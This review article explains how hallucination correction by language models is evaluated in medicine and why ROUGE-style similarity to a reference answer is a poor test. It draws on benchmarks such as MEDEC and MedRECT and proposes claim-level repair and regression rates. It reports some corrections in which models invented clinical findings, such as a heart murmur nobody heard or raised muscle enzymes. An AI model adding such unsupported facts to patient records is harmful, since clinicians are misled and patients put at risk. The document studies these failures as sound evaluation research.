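# Evaluating hallucination correction in safety-relevant domains, where similarity to a reference answer is a poor test

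## What is hallucination correction, and who needs proof that it worked?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent text that sometimes contains false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Hallucination correction means finding these statements in a finished text and removing or repairing them, usually with additional language models. Correction changes only the text, not the model that wrote it. In medicine, law, aviation and other regulated fields, people who rely on the corrected text also need evidence that it is better than the original. Most research on how to get that evidence comes from medicine.

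An atrial high-rate episode is a spell of fast rhythm in the upper chambers of the heart, recorded by a pacemaker or similar implant. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) puts the threshold at 170 beats per minute. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, report two generated answers that put it at 175, and the automatic check missed the error in both. If a better check had caught the error and a model had rewritten the sentence, the new version might have the right number. It might also have the right number but lose a condition that stood next to it, or mention only "a rapid atrial rate", which is true but too vague to use. An evaluation of the correction has to tell these outcomes apart. Metrics such as ROUGE, which count the words a rewrite shares with a reference answer, would barely separate 170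 from 175.

### Hallucinations, sources and claims

*A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) describes hallucination as generated text that contradicts its source or outside knowledge, or is not supported by them. The source is the document or record that a language model's answer must agree with, such as a guideline, a patient record or a statute. A reference answer is an example of a good answer that someone writes in advance so that evaluators can compare the system's answer with it. A single guideline table can support many good reference answers, all worded differently.

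Evaluators usually split a long answer into atomic claims, each stating one fact, and judge each claim separately. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025) give the example "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer" in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking*. This claim relates one drug to one kind of tumour, and a reader can look up that relation.

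Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported that the agency approved it in 2019. Extrinsic hallucinations are statements that no source supports. Masimov and colleagues point out that a program can check for contradictions against the source, but checking an unsupported statement requires wider evidence or an expert.

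A text can be judged by its faithfulness or its factual correctness, and these standards can conflict. Faithfulness is agreement with a given source, whether or not the source is right, while factual correctness is agreement with the facts, whether or not the source states them. Qi and colleagues give the example of a news text that misprints the title of Taylor Swift's album *1989* as *1988*. A summary that repeats *1988* is faithful but false. If the summary gives the correct title instead, a strict faithfulness check marks it as an error because it isn't in the source, and a correction system built on that check would change it back to *1988*.

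Clinical notes are a less artificial example of the same problem, because a good note contains conclusions that nobody said aloud. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) proposes criteria for SOAP notes, the structured record of a consultation (subjective, objective, assessment, plan). A claim counts as supported if the transcript states it, if it paraphrases the transcript, or if a trained clinician would reasonably infer it from the symptoms. A drug, dose, frequency or duration with no equivalent in the transcript always counts as hallucinated, however plausible it looks, which is a sensible hard limit. The inference criterion is less definite because it depends on what counts as reasonable, and in this framework a language model judges that.

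### The usual pipeline

One reason to correct a model's output instead of building a model that makes no mistakes is that further training is expensive, as Vladika and colleagues note, and outsiders cannot retrain a closed model at all. Cossio also recounts a theoretical argument. For any computable language model *h*, let *h*[*i*](*s*) be its output on input *s* at stage *i* of its training. Then there is a computable function *f*, representing the correct answers, such that at every stage some input *s* gives *h*[*i*](*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*). The proof constructs *f* to disagree with each stage of the model in turn, so the theorem can't be used to estimate how often a model errs on cardiology questions. It applies equally to the language models that do the correcting.

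Most correction systems follow the same five steps, with local variations.

1. **Generate.** A model writes an answer. Masimov and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for six to seven sentences with specific thresholds and no hedging, since vague wording can carry an error past the check. They gave it no guideline text at this stage, so that errors would arise naturally. Vladika and colleagues supplied guideline passages from the start, an arrangement known as retrieval-augmented generation.
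2. **Split into claims.** A model breaks the answer into atomic claims; the cancer answers in Vladika and colleagues' study yielded a median of seven. The cardiology pipeline also labels each claim as a general guideline statement or a statement about the particular patient, because no guideline can confirm a patient's age.
3. **Retrieve evidence.** For each claim, a search program fetches the passages whose numerical representations lie closest to it. The cardiology pipeline takes five. If the relevant table row is not among them, the next step has to do without it.
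4. **Verify.** The verifier, usually another language model, compares claim and passages. In the cardiology pipeline it returns "supported", "refuted" or "unverifiable", along with the most relevant passage and a one-sentence reason. The cancer pipeline allowed only "true" and "false", which forces a verdict even where the evidence is missing.
5. **Rewrite.** A model receives the refuted claims and repairs them. In the cardiology pipeline it also sees the verifier's reasons, with an instruction to leave everything else alone, and the new answer then goes back through splitting, retrieval and verification, for at most three rounds of correction.

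The loop stops early when the verifier flags no more problems, but the answer may still be wrong. In answers about individual patients, the cardiology pipeline doesn't really check patient-specific claims and automatically labels them all "unverifiable". Correction can also make answers worse. On Vladika and colleagues' test set of 60 questions, it improved 12% of the answers and worsened 2%. On 80 real cases from a tumour board, the meeting at which specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment, it improved 40% and worsened 6%. The evidence for the smaller gain is stronger, because four blinded physicians rated the test set, while one medically trained scientist under supervision rated the tumour board cases. Vladika and colleagues attribute the deterioration to poorly matched passages and possibly to new hallucinations introduced during correction. The audit of the cardiology pipeline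 also traced some of the remaining errors to the correction step.

### Why regulated fields are different

Serious errors in these fields often involve only a few words. In ESC guidelines, a Class I treatment "is recommended" and a Class IIa treatment "should be considered". Replacing the second phrase with the first turns an option into something close to a duty. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, cite a model that recommended tetracycline for a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, where amoxicillin would have been safe and effective. The error is a single drug name, and both drugs are antibiotics.

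Kim and colleagues define a medical hallucination as "any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content". This is broader than "false or unsupported", since a true sentence can mislead by omission. They argue that such errors are harder to spot than ordinary ones because they use medical terms and appear to follow coherent reasoning, so a reader without medical training sees no sign of a mistake. These errors also arise in tasks such as diagnosis, treatment planning and reading laboratory results, where a mistake can directly affect care.

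Trained readers do not always see the same errors either. Kim and colleagues had seven annotators, all with medical degrees or equivalent expertise, mark up what several models wrote about 20 published hospital cases, recording the type of each hallucination and its risk on a scale from 0 to 5. Agreement, measured by an index of overlap between annotators' labels that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.272 for type and 0.347 for risk. Kim and colleagues call this moderate, which overstates it. For one timeline, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, one annotator objected that it omitted a gastric bypass from six years earlier, another that it failed to account for the timing of two visits to the doctor, and a third that it placed findings at the wrong points in time. All three may have been right. A single hallucination rate computed from such labels depends heavily on which annotators' objections are counted.

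Sources in these fields are also revised over time. The ESC updates its guidelines every few years, and a model that learned from an older edition can repeat advice that was correct when that edition appeared. Masimov and colleagues used a separate label, "version mismatch", for claims that followed a different edition from the one in their collection. A verdict of "correct" is therefore hard to interpret without the source's edition and date, and a reference answer can go out of date when its source is revised.

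Under the American Medical Association's guidelines, as Kim and colleagues summarise them, physicians remain responsible for a medical decision even when an AI system contributed to it. Legal liability is less settled. If a hallucination harms a patient, the fault might lie with the developer, the clinician who relied on the output, or the hospital that failed to supervise either. An average score over a thousand answers does little to help a physician defend a single sentence in a patient's record. A link from that sentence to a passage in the current guideline is more useful, provided the link is accurate.

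For now, users do much of the checking. Kim and colleagues surveyed 75 people between September and December 2024, of whom 70 completed the questionnaire. Of these, 37 had encountered hallucinations, and 51 dealt with them by cross-checking other sources. The survey is limited as evidence about doctors at work, because only 23 respondents were physicians and respondents met hallucinations most often in literature reviews (38 mentions, against 15 for diagnosis and 13 for treatment recommendations). Most of those who rated the impact called it low or moderate. But people can only report the hallucinations they noticed, so the survey could miss the dangerous ones, which pass for sound advice.

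More than 80% of physicians use AI tools in their practice, according to Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, who adds that independent evaluations and real-world data on patient outcomes are lacking. Clinicians, hospitals choosing a product, and regulators deciding whether to allow one therefore all need proof. Developers need it too, but they compare versions of a pipeline too often to convene a panel of cardiologists for each, so they need a test that takes less time and money.

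### Ways of scoring, and three measures

Evaluators have three main kinds of method besides comparison with a reference answer. In expert coding, trained specialists label errors according to written categories and rules, and statistics such as Cohen's kappa measure how much the specialists agree. Ontology checks compare the terms in an answer with a formal list of a field's concepts and their relations, such as SNOMED CT for clinical terms. Reference-free metrics work without a reference answer, usually by scoring a text against its source.

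Precision and recall describe how well a verifier finds errors. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are wrong; recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of wrong claims that the verifier flags. With TP for wrong claims that it flags, FP for correct claims that it flags and FN for wrong claims that it misses:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

In one of Vladika and colleagues' experiments, out of every 100 claims, the verifier rightly flagged 6, wrongly flagged 3, missed 2 and rightly passed 89. Its precision was 6/9, about two thirds, and its recall was 6/8, or three quarters (78% on the unrounded counts). Accuracy would be a poor guide, because a verifier that passed every claim would score 92% while catching no errors.

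Precision tends to fall as recall rises. When Vladika and colleagues increased the number of worked examples in their prompts from zero to one to four, recall rose from 44% to 62% to 78%, and precision fell from 95% to 71% to 61%. They preferred recall, reasoning that the rewriting step could dismiss false alarms. It is crucial to test whether it does so reliably, because every false alarm could lead a model to change a sentence that was right.

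Some metrics also apply precision and recall to the answer itself. Precision is then the share of the answer's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of the needed facts that the answer contains. An omission therefore lowers recall without changing precision.

Rank correlation tests a metric against experts by comparing how the two rank the same answers from best to worst. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and around 0 if they are unrelated. One common version, Kendall's tau, counts the pairs of answers that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. If experts rank four corrected answers A, B, C, D and a metric ranks them B, A, C, D, the rankings differ on one of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho, the other common version, uses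 the difference between each answer's two ranks and gives 0.8 for the same rankings.

Neither version accounts for how serious a swap is. If A and B differ only by a comma, while D contains a lethal dose and C does not, a metric that swaps A and B gets the same score, 0.67, as one that swaps C and D.

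## Why is similarity to a reference answer a poor test?

Engineers developed BLEU for machine translation and ROUGE for summaries in the early 2000s to compare versions of a system without paying people to read every output. Once someone has written the reference answers, the scores cost almost nothing and are the same every time. Studies of medical error correction still rely on ROUGE, usually with the newer metrics BERTScore and BLEURT. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *MedGuards* that such metrics treat every word as equally important.

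### How the metrics work

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that an output shares with the reference. Suppose the output has *c* words, the reference has *r* words, and *m* of them match, where each reference word can match only one output word. Then

precision = *m* / *c*

recall = *m* / *r*

F1 = 2*m* / (*c* + *r*)

F1 combines precision and recall, and most papers report it as the ROUGE score. ROUGE-L uses the same formulas, but *m* is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Rearranging a sentence therefore lowers ROUGE-L but leaves ROUGE-1 unchanged.

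BLEU is based on precision alone. It calculates the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference (*p*₁), then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words (*p*₂ to *p*₄). A very short output could reach high precision by leaving most things out, so a brevity penalty (BP) lowers its score. BP is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and *e*^(1 − *r*/*c*) if it is shorter, where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* is the length of the output.

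BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

In Ma and colleagues' example, the reference diagnosis reads "Patient's symptoms are suspected to be due to Schistosoma mansoni", and the output ends in "hepatitis A" instead. The first is a parasitic worm and the second a virus, so a doctor who trusted the output would treat the wrong disease. Yet eight of the ten words match, which gives a precision, recall and F1 of 0.80. These words are also in the same order, so ROUGE-L is 0.80 too. BLEU uses the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences, which are 8/10, 7/9, 6/8 and 5/7. Their product is 1/3, and the fourth root of that gives a score of 0.76.

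The answer "S. mansoni infection probably explains the presentation" is correct but worded differently from the reference. It has seven words and shares only "mansoni" with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 2/(7 + 10), or 0.12. Its BLEU score is zero because no pair of neighbouring words matches. These scores also depend on the software. Some ROUGE programs split "Patient's" at the apostrophe, and the resulting "s" matches the "S." in "S. mansoni", which raises the ROUGE-1 score to 0.22 even though the match has no medical meaning.

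BERTScore measures how similar the words in the output and the reference are, instead of counting exact matches. A language model turns each word of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. Precision is the average similarity between each output word and the reference word with the most similar vector. Recall is the same average taken over the reference words, each matched to its most similar output word. BLEURT is a language model trained on human ratings to predict how a person would rate the output compared with the reference.

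Both can give credit for synonyms, such as "renal" for "kidney", which ROUGE and BLEU cannot. But words used in similar contexts, such as the names of two infections that could cause the same symptoms, can also have similar vectors. The score therefore measures how closely a diagnosis resembles the right one, while the reader needs to know whether it is right.

### Why correction is the worst case

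In correction, the faulty sentence usually shares nearly all its words with the reference before the system changes anything. In summarization or translation, the source text looks quite unlike the reference, so a system has to rewrite it before the two overlap.

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of clinical notes with deliberate errors, includes the case of a 23-year-old man who loses consciousness while pitching in a baseball game. In the faulty note, he "is diagnosed with aortic stenosis", a narrowed heart valve, and the rest of the sentence gives his examination findings. The reference correction replaces only the diagnosis, with "hypertrophic cardiomyopathy", a thickening of the heart muscle, so 22 of the sentence's 24 words stay the same. A system that returned the faulty sentence unchanged would score 0.92 on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L.

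One of the two doctors who took the same test gave the right diagnosis in a new sentence that listed the findings in a different order, left out the words "jugular venous pulse" and added a heart sound that the note mentions elsewhere. By the formulas above, that correction scores 0.86 on ROUGE-1 and 0.68 on ROUGE-L, both lower than the scores for the wrong diagnosis.

The problem is worse for longer sentences. If an error replaces *k* words of an *n*-word sentence with *k* other words, the untouched sentence scores (*n* − *k*)/*n* on ROUGE-1. In the baseball player example, the untouched sentence already scores 0.92, so a correction can add at most 0.08, and a doctor's correction that rewords more than a twelfth of the sentence scores lower than no correction. An evaluation could at least report the score of the untouched sentences as a baseline, but the MEDEC results table doesn't include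 one.

A correction can also lose a negation and still score high. The same note contains the sentence "There are no audible murmurs", and deleting "no" would leave that sentence with a ROUGE-1 score of 0.89. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the note's wrong diagnosis and rewrote this sentence to report a murmur typical of aortic stenosis, although nobody had heard one.

### MEDEC: two doctors against the models of 2024

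MEDEC was the first public benchmark for finding and correcting errors in clinical notes, and it shaped most later work. It contains 3,848 texts, each with one error or none. The errors fall into five types: diagnosis, management (the next step in care), treatment, pharmacotherapy (the choice of drug) and causal organism.

Most of the texts (3,360) come from American medical examination questions. Annotators with medical backgrounds wrote either the right answer or a wrong one into the patient's story. The other 488 are real notes from three University of Washington hospital systems, and medical students put errors into half of them. Each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so that an attentive reader could find it. Seventeen teams used the data in MEDIQA-CORR, a 2024 competition.

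The three subtasks are to decide whether the note contains an error, identify the sentence that contains it, and write a corrected sentence. Ben Abacha and colleagues scored the first two by accuracy. For the third, they averaged ROUGE-1, BERTScore and BLEURT into an aggregate score. Two doctors did the same subtasks without seeing the answers. The table gives their results and those of four language models. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the scores are now useful mainly for judging the metrics.

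| | Error flagged (accuracy) | Sentence located (accuracy) | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | BLEURT | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 0.796 | 0.659 | 0.386 | 0.465 | 0.507 | 0.453 |
| Doctor 2 | 0.716 | 0.668 | 0.726 | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.712 |
| o1-preview | 0.675 | 0.614 | 0.688 | 0.710 | 0.695 | 0.698 |
| GPT-4 | 0.657 | 0.557 | 0.555 | 0.580 | 0.590 | 0.575 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.702 | 0.656 | 0.225 | 0.103 | 0.510 | 0.280 |
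| Phi-3 | 0.528 | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.151 | 0.468 | 0.294 |

Doctor 1 was the best of all at telling faulty notes from correct ones, yet scored far below GPT-4 on correction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet located errors better than any other model but came last in correction, behind Phi-3, a small model that found the right sentence in less than a quarter of the notes. Although it is possible to be good at finding errors and bad at correcting them, a practising doctor who recognises a wrong diagnosis usually knows the right one, so Doctor 1's low correction score needs another explanation.

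Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest part of the explanation. They note that current metrics miss synonyms in medical texts, and give the example of a boy with an inherited immune disorder. The reference calls it Bruton agammaglobulinemia, while several models wrote "X-linked agammaglobulinemia", another name for the same disease. They also observe that Doctor 1 wrote longer corrections than Doctor 2. In the baseball player's note, Doctor 2 changed only the diagnosis, and the correction matched the reference word for word.

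Formatting probably explains much of Claude's result. The prompt specified a sentence number and a corrected sentence but didn't rule out additional text, and Claude often added an explanation. For the boy with the immune disorder, Claude gave the correct diagnosis in a sentence that shares 16 of 17 words with the reference, for a ROUGE-1 of 0.94. Adding fifty words of explanation would lower the score to 0.38. Claude scored slightly higher than Doctor 1 on BLEURT, which doesn't count words.

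A later test supports this reading. *MEDRECT* (Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa, 2025) ran newer models on MEDEC's 597 exam-based test notes with a prompt that banned explanations, and scored their answers by the original rules. Claude Sonnet 4 reached an aggregate score of 0.653, compared with 0.254 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same notes. The newer model is also better at medicine, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to medical knowledge alone.

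GPT-4 also scored higher when the prompt included one worked example, which hinted at the form of the answer. Its aggregate score rose from 0.575 to 0.639, while its accuracy in flagging errors fell slightly.

The scores in the table are also not directly comparable, because the doctors annotated 569 of the 925 test notes, whereas the models processed all 925. The mix of exam texts and hospital notes can't explain Doctor 1's low score, because it was low on both (0.491 and 0.364, against 0.678 and 0.774 for Doctor 2). Some of Doctor 1's corrections also expressed a different medical opinion from the reference. For a tired woman with heartburn and mild anaemia, the reference correction was to refer her for an endoscopy, but Doctor 1 asked for a human papillomavirus test because of an earlier cervical biopsy. With only two doctors and no expert grading of their corrections, nobody can say how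 much of the gap between their scores comes from wording and how much from judgement.

### Missed errors and needless edits

Doctor 2 and Claude both judged the note about the tired woman to be correct. This didn't lower their correction scores, because MEDEC calculates the score only for notes where both the reference and the system offer a correction. Doctor 1 did offer a correction, but it shared only the word "is" with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 was about 0.10.

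This rule favors systems that attempt few corrections. Given 100 notes with errors, one system might attempt the ten easiest and average 0.9 on them, while another attempts ninety and averages 0.7. MEDEC's rule ranks the first system higher, although that system leaves ninety errors in patients' records. Counting every missed error as zero would change the averages to 0.09 and 0.63, putting the second system ahead.

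Iwase and colleagues adopted this second rule for MedRECT, their benchmark of 663 Japanese and 458 English texts, which uses the same three subtasks. In their results, the ranking of two OpenAI models reversed between the two rules. Under MEDEC's rule, GPT-4.1 scored 0.687 and GPT-5 scored 0.666. When missed errors counted as zero, GPT-4.1 scored 0.565 and GPT-5 scored 0.745. GPT-5 had located the faulty sentence in 91% of the notes with errors, and GPT-4.1 in 66%. The two comparisons use slightly different sets of notes and different BERTScore settings, but ROUGE-1 alone shows the same reversal.

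MedErrBench, a benchmark in English, Chinese and Arabic with ten error types, scores the absence of a correction differently, giving a system a full score of 1 whenever it and the answer key both report no error. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this inflated the results of Llama3-8B, which often answered "no error" in Arabic. In MEDEC's test set, 450 of the 925 notes are correct, so under such a rule a program that always answered "no error" would score 0.49 for correction, even with a zero for every error it missed.

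Scoring missed errors as zero still doesn't penalize a model for needless edits. The accuracy and recall that Ben Abacha and colleagues published imply that o1-preview missed only 23 of the 475 errors in MEDEC but flagged 278 of the 450 correct notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 178 errors and flagged 98 correct notes. These false alarms don't affect the correction score, on which o1-preview led all the models.

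MedRECT has the same gap, since its similarity scores cover only notes with a real error. Iwase and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B, partly on MEDEC's training notes, and its correction score on the exam-based notes was 0.714, higher than both doctors' scores. But it told faulty notes from correct ones with only 62% accuracy, compared with 81% and 69% for the doctors, because it raised more false alarms.

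One correct note in MedRECT describes a woman with muscle weakness and a rash. Her routine blood tests came back normal, and her doctor diagnosed dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of muscle and skin. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both "corrected" the note by adding raised muscle enzymes, and Claude also added positive autoantibodies. These findings are typical of the disease, but nothing in the note supports them. Iwase and colleagues say such false positives create unnecessary review work. If the reviewer missed the change, the patient's record would contain invented laboratory results.

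The reference answer can also be wrong. Iwase and colleagues used a language model to screen MEDEC's exam-based test notes for defects, and removed 139 of 597, most often because the supposed error was ambiguous. One note labelled as correct gave a height of "5 ft 40 in". Another listed a cholesterol value of 130 where the other values in the note implied 208. A system that pointed out either problem would have lost marks. Clinicians did not systematically review the screening, so the figure of 139 is an estimate.

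### Right answers with low scores

The best-known recent criticism of ROUGE comes from ordinary question answering. To test a hallucination detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, and many use ROUGE to decide. They label an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score against the reference is below 0.3.

The rule fails on very simple cases. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia and the reference is "Canberra". The answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has six words, one of which matches. Its F1 is therefore 2/7, or 0.29, so the rule counts it as a hallucination.

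*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski et al., 2025) measured how often this happens. Three people judged 200 answers that a small open model, Mistral 7B, had given to questions from Google searches, and they agreed well with one another (Cohen's kappa 0.80). ROUGE caught nearly all the answers they judged wrong (recall 0.957), but its precision was 0.401, so they had judged about three in five of the answers it labelled as hallucinations to be right. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, had the same recall and a precision of 0.736. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which ROUGE and the LLM judge disagreed, so ROUGE's precision on ordinary answers is probably higher. One passage in the paper describes ROUGE as having "high precision", which contradicts the paper's own table and abstract.

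Faulty labels then distort the ranking of detectors. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one; guessing yields 0.5. One simple detector uses perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to its own words. Its AUROC on the Google questions was 0.852 with ROUGE's labels but 0.584, barely better than guessing, with the LLM judge's labels.

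*The Illusion of Progress* reports this as a drop of 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the lower number. Divided by the starting value, the drop is 31%. This drop is also the most extreme case. For the other model in the study, Llama 3.1 8B, the perplexity detector did slightly better on average with the judge's labels than with ROUGE's.

Length caused much of the distortion. Wrong answers tended to be longer, and answers of more than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) always fell below the 0.3 threshold, whether right or wrong. A detector that responds only to length can therefore appear to detect falsehood. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences of Mistral's answers up to four times without changing any facts, the AUROC under ROUGE's labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

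More elaborate metrics did not solve the problem. Across three sets of questions, ROUGE was better than BERTScore and BLEU at separating answers the judge labeled right from those it labeled wrong, for both models.

These results don't apply directly to correction. In short factual answers, a wrong answer rarely shares words with the reference, so when ROUGE errs, it is usually by marking a right answer wrong. In correction, it can also make the opposite mistake, because a text with its error left in place can score 0.92. A recall of 0.957 on wrong trivia answers is therefore not evidence that ROUGE would catch a wrong diagnosis in an otherwise perfect sentence.

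Similarity scores can also penalize correct answers, as two medical examples suggest. In MedRECT, an 80-year-old woman with lung cancer tells her doctor that she wants "to end it all". In the reference correction, the doctor acknowledges her distress and asks her to say more. GPT-5 had the doctor first ask about suicidal plans and make sure that she was safe, which is clinically defensible but shares little wording with the reference. The second example is MedGuards, a system that divides error correction among several language models. When Ma and colleagues let a second model revise the first one's correction, ROUGE-1 dropped from 0.537 to 0.367, although the system flagged and located errors exactly as well as before. They suspect that the models produced different valid corrections that were hard to reconcile. We can't tell from the scores whether the second model damaged the text or only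 reworded it.

A hospital choosing a product faces the same uncertainty. In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on French patient documents at Lausanne University Hospital. The best model's summaries of discharge letters scored 0.169 on ROUGE, after a penalty, and the researchers judged their quality to be low. They may well be right, but a summary can get that score because it is wrong, because it is incomplete, or because it says the same things as the reference in different words.

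Clinicians also read some of the outputs and found hallucinations in 55% of the translations by one model, Meditron3-Phi4, a result that a hospital can act on. The same model ranked last on a vector-based similarity metric, so in this case the metric was consistent with the clinicians' findings.

### Where overlap does track the facts

Similarity scores can separate systems that differ widely in quality. A clinician who graded 50 Chinese corrections for MedErrBench gave Gemini 2.0 Flash an average of 0.52 and GPT-4o-mini 0.17. Their ROUGE-1 scores on the Chinese test set were 0.569 and 0.244.

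Similarity scores are less reliable for measuring the size of an improvement. Adding MedGuards to GPT-4o-mini nearly doubled its ROUGE-1 score on MEDEC, from 0.300 to 0.571. Two doctors also rated samples of the corrections, and their ratings rose by about a quarter, from 0.383 to 0.475. They rated only 20 cases per system and gave identical marks in 57.5% of all the cases they rated. The ROUGE-1 score also includes credit for correct notes that the system rightly left unchanged, so part of its rise reflects better error detection.

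The strongest evidence in favour of word overlap comes from an earlier study of a different task. Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*, compared 21 metrics with expert annotations on seven datasets of machine-written clinical notes and summaries. For three datasets, annotators with medical training listed the facts in each text and marked them as correct, incorrect, hallucinated or omitted. The researchers then calculated Pearson correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

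ROUGE-1 recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output, and factual recall is the share of its facts that appear there. The two correlated fairly well, at 0.55, 0.57 and 0.80, an average of 0.64. BERTScore's recall had an average correlation of 0.66 with factual recall. Although ROUGE-1 only counts words, its result makes sense, because a generated note may leave out many of the reference's facts, and the words for those facts are then missing too.

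The highest correlation, 0.80, came from a dataset whose reference notes were drafted by summarisation models and then edited by people, so references and outputs were likely to share phrasing. Ben Abacha and colleagues give this as a partial reason for ROUGE's good results on these notes. The other two datasets, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.57, are a better guide to how ROUGE performs with independently written references.

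For hallucinations the picture is much weaker. A useful metric should fall as the hallucination rate rises, and so have a correlation near −1. ROUGE-1 recall averaged −0.20 over all seven datasets, and on one of them the correlation was 0.02, no relation at all. The best of the 21 metrics reached only −0.38. Giving medical terms twice the weight of other words in BERTScore's precision moved its correlation with hallucinations from −0.30 to −0.32, so emphasis on medical vocabulary did not help much by itself. (Ma and colleagues later proposed a score for corrections, KPCS, that checks for specific keywords.)

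The MEDEC paper justifies its choice of metrics by citing this study's 2023 results as evidence that ROUGE-1, BERTScore and BLEURT "highly correlate with human judgments on clinical texts". They did so for whole notes, where the main question was how many of the needed facts the text included. A faulty MEDEC sentence typically has one wrong term in an otherwise complete statement, so the relevant result is the metrics' correlation with hallucinations. This averaged between −0.19 and −0.30 for the variants of those three metrics, except for ROUGE-1 precision, which averaged −0.35.

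## How should a correction be scored?

A similarity score depends only on the corrected text and the reference answer, so a corrector gets credit for everything that was already right in the original answer. Because a correction is a change, an evaluator has to judge it by checking what the corrector did with each claim in the original.

### Following each claim through the correction

In an invented example, a set of answers contains 1,000 atomic claims, of which 60 are wrong. The verifier flags 45 of the wrong claims and 45 correct ones, so its recall is 75% and its precision 50%. The rewriting model fixes 36 of the flagged wrong claims, deletes 4 and leaves 5 wrong. Of the 45 flagged correct claims, it leaves 30 intact, weakens 9 and makes 6 wrong. The table sorts all 1,000 claims by outcome, using the threshold of 170 beats per minute for atrial high-rate episodes as an illustration.

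| Before → after | Illustration | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | "175" becomes "170" | 36 |
| Wrong → still wrong | "175" stays, or becomes "165" | 20 |
| Wrong → deleted | the sentence with "175" disappears | 4 |
| Right → right | "170" stays, perhaps in a reworded sentence | 925 |
| Right → weakened | "170" becomes "a rapid rate" | 9 |
| Right → wrong | "170" becomes "175" | 6 |

The 20 claims that stay wrong are the 15 that the verifier missed and the 5 that the rewriting model failed to fix. Four rates follow from the table:

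repair rate = (wrong → right) / (wrong before) = 36/60 = 60%

rate of correction-introduced errors = (right → wrong) / (right before) = 6/940 = 0.6%

residual error rate = (wrong after) / (claims after) = 26/996 = 2.6%

content loss = (right → weakened or deleted) / (right before) = 9/940 = 1.0%

Correction reduces the number of errors from 60 to 26, but the corrector introduced 6 of those 26. Their rate of 0.6% looks negligible because it is a share of all 940 correct claims, few of which the rewriting model received. The six errors are 13% of the correct claims it did receive and 23% of the errors that remain. (Masimov and colleagues report 35% for this last share in their cardiology pipeline.) Any published figure for introduced errors should state its denominator.

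Comparing only the total number of errors before and after correction would miss these six errors. A second corrector that repaired 34 errors and introduced none would also leave 26. A hospital should prefer the second corrector, because a clinician who has already checked a draft is unlikely to look for new mistakes in sentences that were correct.

We can also use these rates to work out when it is better not to correct a text. The corrector in the example removes two thirds of the errors and makes 0.64% of the correct claims wrong. If it kept those rates on a text with only 5 errors in 1,000 claims, it would remove about 3 errors and add about 6, leaving about 8. It adds as many errors as it removes when a text has just under 10 errors per 1,000 claims.

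Real corrections can contain errors that the example doesn't. A corrector can replace one wrong threshold with another or add a new false sentence, and both should count as correction-introduced errors. To catch them, evaluators have to trace every original claim into the new text, then check any claims there that have no match in the original. A wrong dose and a wrong publication year also count equally in the four rates, so the rates need a separate weighting for severity.

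### Gains and harms, measured separately

The clearest use of this accounting is outside medicine, in optimization modelling, where a language model turns a planning problem described in words into equations and code. One wrong symbol can ruin the result, as when the model writes 5*B* ≤ 2*A* but the problem requires 5*B* ≥ 2*A*. In *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) could run the code before and after repair and compare each result with a known answer. They report Rescue (the share of wrong outputs that the repair corrected), Regression (the share of right outputs that it made wrong) and Error Coverage (the share of wrong outputs that the screening step did not pass as clean).

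For one simple pipeline, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 64.9%. At first, 55.2% of outputs were wrong, and the pipeline fixed 36.9% of those (Rescue), which raised accuracy by 20.4 percentage points. It also made 0.6% of the correct outputs wrong (Regression), which lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. Error Coverage was 94.1%, so the system had noticed a possible problem in most of the outputs it failed to repair. A developer who saw only the final accuracy might have spent months on better error detection, when the weak step was repair. Wu and colleagues add that a correct final number does not prove that every equation is faithful to the problem. They also count whole outputs, whereas a medical evaluation would count claims.

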